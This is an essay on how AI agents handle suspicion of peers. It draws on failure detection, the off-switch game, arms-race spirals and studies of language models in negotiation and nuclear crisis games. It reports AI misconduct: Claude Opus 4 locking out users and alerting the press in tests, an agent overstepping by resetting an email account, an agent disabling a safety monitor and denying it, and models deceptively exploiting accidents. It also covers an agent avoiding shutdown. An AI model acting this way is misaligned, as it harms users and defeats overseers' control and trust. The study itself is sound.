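If a saboteur always lies, a friendly answer is equally likely from either party and the agent learns nothing. If the agent initially puts the probability of sabotage at 95%, asking is almost useless even when a saboteur lies only half the time. A friendly answer then lowers that probability only to 90.5%, just below the threshold, so waiting is barely better than the lockout the agent had planned.

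Silence is also ambiguous. If colleagues leave about a third of messages unread, as the coding agents in Mediratta et al. did, and a saboteur lies half the time and otherwise stays silent, then neither an answer nor silence from the suspect would change the decision in either row. Asking the suspect is then useless, and the agent should ask the user instead.

### Suspicion on a scale

Designers of distributed systems face a similar choice whenever a machine stops responding. A traditional failure detector reports only "trust" or "suspect". *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) proposed a detector that reports a level of suspicion and lets each program set its own response to each level.

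The monitored machine sends regular short messages called *heartbeats*. The detector records the recent intervals between them, 1,000 in most of the tests, and fits a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. From this it estimates *P*_later(*t*), the probability that the next heartbeat will arrive more than *t* after the last one. The level of suspicion is

φ = −log₁₀ *P*_later(*t*_now − *T*_last),

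where *T*_last is the time of the last heartbeat. A program that acts when φ reaches 1 has about a 10% chance of hearing from the machine after all. The chance is about 1% at φ = 2 and 0.1% at φ = 3. If heartbeats arrive once a second with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, φ reaches 3 after about 1.6 seconds. On a less regular connection with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, it takes about 2.5.

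These percentages are the probability of a silence this long if the machine is working, not the probability that it has crashed given the silence. A program that acts at φ = 3 would wrongly suspect a healthy machine about once in 1,000 heartbeats, or 86 times a day at one heartbeat per second. If the machine crashes once a year, almost every suspicion will be false.

Hayashibara and colleagues tested their detector between Switzerland and Japan for a week in April 2004. The computer in Switzerland sent 5,845,712 heartbeats, of which about 0.4% never arrived, and the longest gap lasted about two minutes. Neither computer failed, so every suspicion was a false alarm. False alarms became rarer as the threshold for φ rose to 2, and dropped sharply again between 8 and 12. Below that range, single lost heartbeats caused many of them. By the formula, a healthy machine should reach φ = 8 only once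 in 100 million heartbeats. But a normal distribution fitted to ordinary delays makes almost no allowance for a lost message, so the detector treated a common event as nearly impossible. The agent that never considered the colleague became sure of sabotage in the same way.

A higher threshold also delays detection of real crashes. In this test, the average detection time rose sharply once the threshold passed 10 or 11. Apache Pekko, a current software toolkit, still uses the formula in its *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* and lets developers choose the threshold.

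The main advantage of a scale of suspicion is that a program can start with mild measures. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master computer that assigns jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, the master stops sending a worker new jobs. At a moderate level, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and only at a high level does it remove the worker and release its resources.

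The agent with the shared file could similarly suspend the peer's access for an hour. Suppose this does 2 units of harm to an innocent colleague and limits a saboteur's damage to 1 unit.

| | Cost if saboteur | Cost if colleague | Expected loss at 20% | Expected loss at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.75 |
| Suspend for an hour | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| Lock out | 0 | 50 | 40 | 2.5 |

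With these figures, suspension is the best choice whenever the probability of sabotage is between 33% and 98%. Having this option also makes a bad list of explanations much less dangerous. The agent that wrongly puts the chance of sabotage at 95% would now choose suspension, which would reduce its true expected loss from 40 to 1.8.

### Giving the accused time to answer

SWIM, a protocol that large groups of machines use to track which members are working, gives a machine suspected of failing a chance to reply. Each member regularly picks another and sends it a short message. If no acknowledgment comes back, it asks several other members to try. If they get no acknowledgment either, the first member marks the silent machine as "suspect" and tells the rest of the group. The suspect can clear itself by announcing that it is alive. If no announcement arrives within a time limit, the group declares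 the machine failed.

This works badly when the accuser is slow. An overloaded member may miss an acknowledgment that arrived on time, and then miss the announcement that would have cleared the suspect. In *Lifeguard*, Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017) overloaded some of the machines in a group of 100 virtual machines. Overloading four was enough to make healthy machines wrongly declare, hundreds of times, that other healthy machines had failed. Their three-part remedy, also called Lifeguard, makes a member slower to accuse others when there are signs that it is unhealthy itself.

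- Each member keeps a score from 0 to 8 of how unreliable it has recently been. The score rises by one when an expected reply doesn't arrive or when the member has to clear itself of suspicion, and falls by one after each successful check. At the highest score, the member waits 4.5 seconds for an acknowledgment instead of half a second.
- A member that suspects a peer waits much longer before declaring it failed, unless other members independently report the same suspicion. In a group of 128 with the most cautious settings, a lone accuser waits about 63 seconds. One independent report cuts this to 37 seconds, two to 21 and three to 11.
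- Any member that checks on a suspect tells it about the suspicion, so that it can respond sooner.

Dadgar and colleagues tested this on 128 copies of their company's software and paused some of them. The results below are for the most cautious settings.

| | SWIM | With Lifeguard |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms about healthy members | 339,002 | 5,193 |
| False alarms raised by members that were themselves healthy | 1,326 | 25 |
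| Time to first detection of a paused member (median) | 12.44 s | 12.45 s |
| Time exceeded in 1% of cases | 16.96 s | 17.90 s |
| Time exceeded in 0.1% of cases | 19.40 s | 21.20 s |

Lifeguard removed more than 98% of the false alarms with almost no increase in typical detection time, though the slowest detections took about 6% to 9% longer and it sent about 11% more messages. With its least cautious settings, it detected paused members about 45% faster than SWIM and still raised 68% fewer false alarms at healthy members. A detector can therefore reduce both false alarms and detection delays by using information that it previously ignored. The false alarms were counted over many runs with artificial pauses, so the totals do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary use.

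More than 99% of SWIM's false alarms came from members that were sometimes paused themselves. A language-model agent could check itself for delays before it accuses another agent. If its own commands have been timing out, or it has unread messages, it has reason to wait longer. Reports from other agents should shorten its wait only if those agents have made their own observations.

### Making a wrong guess harmless

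A *lease*, which Gray and Cheriton described in 1989, lets a system carry on without deciding whether a silent machine has failed. It gives a machine the right to use something, such as a file, for a fixed time, and a working machine keeps renewing it. If the renewals stop, the other machines wait for the lease to run out. One of them can then take over, whether the old holder has crashed or is only slow.

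But a stalled holder may resume after its lease has expired and write to the file without noticing the expiry. *Fencing* prevents this. Each new lease comes with a higher number than the last, and the storage system refuses any write with a lower number than one it has already received. Suppose machine A holds lease 7 and stalls. Machine B receives lease 8 and writes to the file. When A resumes and tries to write with number 7, the storage system refuses.

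These techniques also have drawbacks. After a real crash, the other machines have to wait for the lease to expire. A shorter lease reduces the wait but is more likely to run out while a working machine is just slow, and that machine may then lose work. Unlike fencing, leases also require clocks that run at nearly the same speed.

Leases could have helped the three migrating agents in Anthropic's experiment, since only one at a time would have been able to replace the server. But leases would not have settled which agent's user should get the final version. The agents also had full administrative control, so a determined one could have disabled the leases. Fencing protects against a hostile agent only if that agent can neither forge a fencing number nor reach the data by another route.

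### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a related choice as a game between a human and a robot that is unsure what the human wants. The robot can carry out an action at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or press the off switch.

Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, and let switching off have value 0. Acting at once has expected value E[*U*]. A rational human who knows *U* will allow the action only if *U* is positive, so deferring has expected value E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than E[*U*] or 0, so the robot never does worse by leaving the switch alone.

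For example, suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human will stop the action if it is harmful. The difference of 6 is the value of asking a question whose answer is always right, as in the lockout example. If the robot were certain of the action's value, the difference would be zero.

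According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), whether a robot should defer to a human essentially depends on how confident it is in its own choice and in the human's. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε. In the example above, deferring is still better as long as ε is below 46%. But a robot that is 99% sure the action is worth +10 should defer only if ε is below 2%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch.

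Overconfidence is therefore dangerous in this game, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) also points out. An agent that hasn't considered the true explanation may be nearly certain of a wrong one, and will then see little to gain from deferring to a human in exactly the cases where the human could correct it.

### When the human and the agent see different things

The original game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. Garber and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that even an agent that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human may sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown.

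In a simple example, an agent wants to shut down a database. From what the human can see, shutting it down is worth +10 in 40% of cases and −10 in 60%, an average of −2, so the human would press the off switch. But the agent has read a log showing that this is one of the good cases. Deferring to the human would therefore be worth 0, while acting at once would be worth 10, even though the agent and the human want the same thing and neither has made a mistake.

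The agent can resolve the disagreement by showing the human the log, provided the human can read and trust it. But Garber and colleagues also found that limited communication can make an agent defer less often when both sides play optimally. This could happen, for example, if a short message from the human gives the agent enough information to act without waiting for the human's decision.

The argument from private information has a serious weakness in practice, because an agent that has misread the log would make the same calculation. The human sees only an agent shutting down a database and cannot tell whether it read the log correctly. An agent that believes it knows more than its overseer should therefore send the log itself, not just its conclusion, and wait if the delay would do little harm.

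### Accusing users on partial evidence

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests in which Opus 4 had command-line access, saw apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and was told to take initiative. It often took drastic action against the users, such as locking them out of systems or emailing the press and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if an agent received incomplete or misleading information.

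Later in 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one model to test others in simulated situations. Some of these models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models might be responding more to the pattern of a story about wrongdoing than to any real harm.

Even a fairly accurate model would make many false accusations if real wrongdoing is rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves fraud, and a model reports 90% of the fraudulent tasks and 1% of the honest ones. In a million tasks, it would make 90 correct reports and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its accusations would be right, far below the 91% threshold for the lockout. Anthropic built the test scenarios to provoke the behavior, so they don't measure how often it would happen in practice.

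### An agent that asked the wrong person

An agent can also take disproportionate action after asking for permission. In February 2026, for *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several agents their own email accounts and broad control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents. One agent, Ash, was built on Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher, Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the email that contained the password.

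Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and described resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved the reset, and approved it again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail. It also did not reliably check that the secret was gone.

Ash asked for confirmation before acting, but only from Natalie, who wanted the email deleted. Chris, who owned the agent and would bear the consequences, had no say. Ash learned almost nothing from Natalie's second confirmation, since she had already made her wishes clear. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to measure how common they are, so this case only shows that such a failure can happen. Ash had no hostile motive, but it misjudged who had the authority to approve the reset and how much harm was acceptable for the sake of one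 email.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that an AI could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission. But it asks Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out for now, because the model's judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes could do great harm. Claude should instead raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline to continue. Anthropic also prefers that Claude raise doubts before starting a task, since abandoning one halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting.

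OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where their instructions run out. As one of its safeguards against misaligned goals, the previous version already advised a model to consider which of its actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). The new version adds a section on using past conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

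In unclear, sensitive or costly cases, the model should state its assumption or ask. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. If the bill is for $5,000 and the change has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, paying without asking has an expected loss of $100, which far outweighs the effort of sending a short message. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred.

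OpenAI does not want its model to take inferences about intent too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model replaces people's judgment with its own when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model may point out what a user has overlooked, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This rule would have applied to the Claude agents that misread evidence that they were operating on the real internet, if they had been OpenAI's.

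Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't help a model learn what to do in hard cases. The bill is an easy case, because asking takes little effort and the user is available. A case where a peer may be a saboteur and no human is awake to ask is much harder.

Written guidance also does not guarantee the behavior. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In a case that OpenAI made public about a week before the update, an agent disabled a safety monitor and afterwards falsely said that it had not.

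### The case against too much caution

Waiting and asking can be unsafe. If the suspected saboteur could destroy a database worth 500 instead of doing damage worth 5, the threshold for a lockout would fall from 91% to 50/550, or about 9%. If the probability of sabotage were 20%, waiting would have an expected loss of 100, compared with 40 for a lockout. A rule that always requires near certainty before a lockout would be wrong here, and an attacker would benefit from it. The short suspension would be better than either if it still worked, but an agent may not have that option.

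Questions also take up people's time. With the original losses, a question that adds a loss of 0.5 is not worth asking if the probability of sabotage is below 10%, and in most of an agent's everyday dealings with its colleagues the probability should be well below that. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents readily asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. An instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took several days to refine, partly because the agent at first made the opposite mistake of acting too often, and kept answering emails it had already answered.

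*The Veto Variable* describes earlier work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who found that when a human is not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on the human's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows every instruction literally. This holds only if the agent has a good model of those preferences. An agent that wrongly believes its model is good would override people just as readily, which is a strong reason to require evidence of past accuracy before giving an agent this freedom.

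The harm from waiting can also grow over time. If a saboteur does 5 units of damage every hour and the agent expects to learn nothing for ten hours, waiting could allow 50 units of damage, and the threshold for a lockout falls to 50%. An agent that waits should therefore set a time to decide again, as SWIM does for each suspect, and meanwhile look for evidence that would change the decision.

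## When both sides are guessing at each other's intentions

The lockout calculations treated the peer's behavior as fixed. But a peer that loses its access will look for an explanation, and its conclusion will affect what it does next. When two parties react to each other this way, a wrong belief about the other's intentions can cause the behavior it predicts. None of the agents in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions had been told to sabotage anyone, but the first ones to defend themselves did in fact sabotage the others.

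### How a suspicion creates its own evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two neighboring countries both want only to be safe, and country A thinks there is a 20% chance that country B is planning an attack. Both add troops every year as a precaution. A assumes that a country planning an attack would add troops in 90% of years. It assumes that a peaceful country would do so in only 30%, because A knows its own intentions are harmless and sees no reason for anyone to fear it. In fact, a peaceful B would also add troops in 90% of years, in response to A's new troops.

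| Years in which B has added troops | A's estimate that B is planning an attack | The estimate if A allowed for B's fear of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 20% |
| 2 | 69% | 20% |
| 3 | 87% | 20% |

The last column never changes, because a frightened B and an aggressive B are equally likely to add troops. A considers the right two explanations but misjudges how likely B is to add troops under one of them, which is a form of misspecification. If B makes the same mistake about A, each will be almost 90% sure after three years that the other is planning a war, with real troops as evidence. By then the suspicion may be partly true, since a country that expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

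### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, a problem political scientists call the *security dilemma*. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis used it to explain how two states that both want peace can end up close to war. In this *spiral model*, each side thinks its own peaceful aims are obvious, so it takes the other's military preparations as a sign of aggression and responds with more of its own. The remedy is to reassure the other side, for example with concessions.

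The *deterrence model* assumes that the adversary wants to expand and is testing how much resistance it will meet. Such a state takes concessions as weakness and asks for more, so the remedy is to stand firm. Supporters of the spiral model often cite the months before the First World War, while supporters of the deterrence model cite the 1930s, when concessions failed to stop Hitler. Jervis pointed out that the two sides mostly disagree about the adversary's intentions. Either model is a good guide to dealing with the kind of adversary it describes, but following it with the other kind is dangerous.

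Some observations could help to tell the two kinds apart.

| What happens | If the other side wants safety | If the other side wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses between weapons | It prefers ones that are mainly useful for defense | It needs some that can cross a border |
| Its rival builds defenses that cannot attack | It has little reason to object | It looks for a way around them |
| Its rival makes a small concession | It may return the gesture | It takes the gain and asks for more |
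| Its rival is briefly weak | It leaves the opportunity alone | It is tempted to use it |

None of these tests is decisive. Many weapons can be used for both attack and defense, and a frightened state may suspect that a concession is a trick, so the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that a state announce a series of small concessions and continue with them for a while even if the other side doesn't respond. A patient attacker can also imitate a peaceful state, as Hamas did when it stayed out of two rounds of fighting before October 2023. The most useful tests are therefore ones an attacker could pass only by weakening itself, such as giving up a weapon it would need.

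### One mistake between two cooperative players

The *prisoner's dilemma* shows how a single mistake can start a spiral even when both players follow a sensible rule. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

*Tit-for-tat* is the rule of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Two players who follow it will cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. Suppose player 1 defects by accident in round 2.

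| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |

The players keep taking turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation, but it may also leave both players defecting in every round.

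To find the long-run average, consider the four possible pairs of moves: both cooperate, only player 1 defects, only player 2 defects, or both defect. When the players copy each other, each pair leads to exactly one pair in the next round, and no two pairs lead to the same one. Copying therefore doesn't favor any of the four. Random mistakes don't favor any of them either, because they are as likely to turn cooperation into defection as the reverse. Over a long game, the players spend a quarter of the rounds in each, and the average is

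(3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would do just as well. Making mistakes rarer delays the decline but doesn't prevent it if the game is long enough.

### How often to forgive

Two players can escape a feud if they sometimes forgive a defection by cooperating after it. Raising the probability of forgiveness, *q*, ends feuds sooner but also lets deliberate defections go unpunished more often, which limits how high *q* can safely be.

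Suppose a player defects once on purpose and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 5 − 3 = 2 points in the first round. In the next round, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which costs the defector 3 points. Defecting once doesn't pay if

2 ≤ 3(1 − *q*), which means *q* ≤ 1/3.

A player that always defects averages 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* points. If *q* is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The first limit is stricter, so the most generous safe rule is to forgive one defection in three. In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations*, Nowak and Sigmund (1992) simulated many generations of players in which the more successful rules became more common. Tit-for-tat helped drive out the defectors, and then this more generous version replaced it.

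If both players forgive a third of the time, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation returns. If 1% of moves are mistakes, each player averages 2.97 points, compared with 2.25 for strict tit-for-tat.

Against a player that always defects, the generous player still averages only 0.67 points to the defector's 2.33, while strict tit-for-tat gets close to 1. The defector would have earned more by cooperating, but this won't stop someone who aims to do harm. The safe rate of forgiveness also depends on payoffs that a player may have misjudged. If a lone defector gets 5.5 points instead of 5, the rate falls to one in six. If both players know which round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so past cooperation is a poor guide to what they will do in that round.

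A player that knows it made a mistake can help by accepting one retaliation without answering it. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that such *contrition* works well when players sometimes make the wrong move. It is much less useful when a player has misread the other's move, because then neither player thinks it has anything to make up for, but generosity can end feuds started by either kind of error.

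### Why no exchange of messages makes both sides certain

Two sides trying to explain a mistake over an unreliable channel can never be completely sure that they have understood each other, even though explaining seems simpler than waiting for forgiveness. Halpern and Moses show why with a puzzle about two generals, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. The generals camp on opposite hills and will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

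General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know this, so B sends a confirmation. The confirmation arrives too, but B doesn't know that, and B knows A won't attack without it. A must therefore confirm the confirmation, and so on. No number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan works, and take the smallest number of deliveries it could work with. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it didn't. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

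The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one step to this series. Halpern and Moses proved that the generals can guarantee a joint attack only if the attack is common knowledge, and that messages cannot create common knowledge when delivery isn't guaranteed. *Common knowledge revisited* concludes that neither general ever attacks under any correct plan.

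Announcing a fact publicly can let people draw conclusions that they couldn't if each were told it privately. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that someone is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, since her own forehead might be clean. Their father then tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is. Both say no. Alice now realizes that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have said yes, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way. If their father had told each child privately, Alice still wouldn't have known that Bob knew someone was muddy, so she couldn't have learned anything from his answer.

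### Why partial assurance still helps

The generals never attack because each insists on being certain that the other will too. If a messenger gets lost 10% of the time, A could send one and attack regardless, while B attacks only if the message arrives. A would then attack alone 10% of the time. With three messengers, each equally likely to get lost independently of the others, this falls to 0.1%.

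Asking for a confirmation only slightly reduces the risk that one side attacks alone. Suppose B attacks on receiving A's message, but A now attacks only on receiving B's confirmation. The risk of a lone attack falls from 10% to 9%, and the side at risk is now B instead of A.

The problem is harder when the enemy chooses which messengers to stop. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) examine a method by Varghese and Lynch for this case. One general secretly picks a random number from 1 to *R* and includes it in every message. Over *R* rounds, each general counts how many steps of "I know that you know" the messages have established, and attacks only if the count has reached the secret number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so only one value of the secret number can make one general attack without the other. The chance of picking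 that value is 1/*R*, or 10% with ten rounds and 1% with a hundred, provided the enemy doesn't know the secret number. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum show that no method can guarantee a lower risk.

Agents that suspect each other can also limit the harm from a misunderstanding. Suppose the Rust agent stops interfering for ten minutes and sends a message explaining its orders. If the message goes unread, the agent has lost only ten minutes. If the other agent stops as well, both have some evidence about each other's intentions, and the next pause can be longer.

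### How negotiating agents lose and repair a shared understanding

Language-model agents can misunderstand each other even when every message arrives. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of these resources. In each round, the agents could send up to five messages each before choosing their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing. The 720 games had four rounds each and used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, all of which could find the best division alone when given all the information.

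Pairs did much better when they could exchange messages. In the games with the most conflict between projects, they earned 63% of the best possible total with messages and 18% without. They still asked for too much in 15.7% of all rounds. A language model that reviewed the transcripts labeled 42% of these failures as cases where an agent had abandoned an agreement. Its labels matched human judgments only moderately well, so that share is approximate.

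An agent that breaks an agreement looks like a cheat to its partner. In some cases that impression was roughly right, because the agent had proposed a plan, got its partner to agree and then switched to one that gave itself more. In others, the agent's private notes showed it working out a new division from scratch, without mentioning the one it had proposed. The partner would see the same broken promise in both cases. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated confusion from deliberate defection.

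The agents recovered well from obvious failures. They almost never repeated a division that had exceeded the supply, and they earned points in 83% of the rounds that followed such a failure. Less obvious failures lasted longer. When a division worked but was not the best available, pairs with the same projects repeated it unchanged 29% of the time.

In a further test with one pairing of models, Yao and colleagues showed both agents each other's projects from the start. The share of rounds in which the agents misunderstood each other's plans or needs fell from 37.5% to 1%, but the rate of abandoned agreements only fell from 14.8% to 13.8%. So knowing what a partner wants is not enough to make an agent keep an agreement. The study did not test a written record of the agreement that each agent has to check before it acts. This might help with promises that agents forget, but would do less about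 those they break deliberately.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad, and the KGB had set up a project called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. It is still disputed whether the exercise nearly started a real war.

The main evidence that the 1983 war scare was real is a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published it in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a twelve-year effort to have it released. The board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Some American aircraft had practiced taxiing out of hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet side flew more than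 36 intelligence flights, grounded most other aircraft for a week and moved nuclear weapons to the units that would use them.

American intelligence had judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The board called this judgment overconfident and warned against assuming that the Kremlin would trust the United States not to start a war just because Americans knew their country would not. Country A made the same mistake in the example with the troops.

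Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Soviet leaders never feared the Able Archer exercise was cover for an attack, and that RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time. He traces most of the evidence for the scare to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. Four well-known accounts are versions of Gordievsky's recollections, so they should count as a single source. He also smuggled out documents about RYaN, but none connects it to the exercise. Senior Soviet officials don't mention Able Archer in their memoirs, and the historians who have used Eastern European archives the most are also the most doubtful about the scare.

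Miles also points out that the board worked from American files and interviews with American and British officials. Its report is therefore better evidence that some Americans believed the Soviets were afraid than that the Soviets were. The board wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" and that the depth of that concern was hard to gauge. But the KGB's archives remain mostly closed, so a lack of evidence in the available documents isn't conclusive. The unusual military activity suggests that some commanders were worried, but there is little evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first.

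Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, made a decision that looks reasonable on either account. He saw signs that parts of the Soviet forces were going on alert and advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response. A Western alert would have confirmed the Soviets' fears if they were frightened, and he lost little by waiting if they were calm. Waiting would have been dangerous only if the Soviets were preparing an attack. The board praised the result but said that Perroots had acted on instinct, because nobody had told officers like him that Soviet thinking might have changed.

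### Language models in nuclear crisis games

An experimenter can ask a model to forecast its opponent's behavior before every move, whereas historians can't read the forecasts that Soviet and American commanders made about each other in 1983. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, collected such forecasts in 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

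On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each option a value to measure how far off the predictions were. Conventional military action went up to 100, the first use of a nuclear weapon was 450, and full nuclear war was 1,000.

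| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of forecasts | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average bias | Expected 6 too much | Expected 43 too little | Expected 55 too much |

These figures make the forecasts look better than they were. The conventional options are so close together on the scale that a model could predict limited sanctions (20) when the actual move was artillery fire and air strikes (60), and still be within 50 points.

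The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level option, the mildest of which was announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the computer would replace it with an option one to three steps more severe. Only that model knew about the accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. The rules allowed a model to explain itself in its public statement, and a contrite player would have admitted the accident and accepted one retaliation. Payne instead quotes models that planned to exploit their accidents. Claude, for example, reasoned that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Payne doesn't report how often the models admitted their accidents.

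Payne also describes cases of *projection*, in which a model assumed that its opponent reasoned as it did, much like mirror-imaging in human analysts. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but when they were higher, its actions were often more aggressive than its signals. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", although Claude described such surprises in its private reasoning as a deliberate strategy. Payne says that projection was only occasional, and gives examples but no count.

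### Forecasts that failed at the deadline

GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. In games that ended on a known turn, it won six of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end. Its opponents had based their forecasts on its earlier restraint, and those forecasts were wrong.

In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but predicted only a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities, and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 instead chose the last step before full nuclear war, and an accident escalated it to full war. Both models considered the right explanation but gave it too little weight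 in their forecasts.

A third case shows that deceit is hard to judge from the outcome. On turn 19 of a 20-turn game, Gemini expected an all-out conventional attack, and GPT-5.2 launched several nuclear strikes, which an accident again raised to full war. Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but by his figures, its signal that turn matched the strikes it chose. According to the appendix, players saw each other's signals only on the following turn, so Gemini could not have seen this one in time.

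The games give some support to both of Jervis's models. In one scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond the mildest nuclear signal. As the spiral model predicts, two restrained players avoided a spiral. But when GPT-5.2 showed the same restraint towards Claude, Claude took advantage of it, which fits the deterrence model. Recognizing a spiral was not enough to stop it. Claude described the danger clearly in two games, but backed down in only one and launched a nuclear campaign in the other.

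### Criticism of the accidents and the framing

The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents in Payne's games could only make a move more severe. In the prisoner's dilemma with errors, a player can also cooperate by mistake. Accidents caused two of the three full nuclear wars, and those wars ended the game at once, so neither side could explain what had happened. The post also criticizes Payne for counting accidental moves when he described how far each model was willing to escalate.

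This criticism is fair. Payne acknowledges in his main text that GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, but several of his footnotes say it did. His short summary, *Shall we play a game?*, correctly attributes only one of the wars to a deliberate choice and the others to accidents. But the accident rule doesn't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme moves before the accidents made them worse, and most of the failed forecasts would have been badly wrong even without the accidents.

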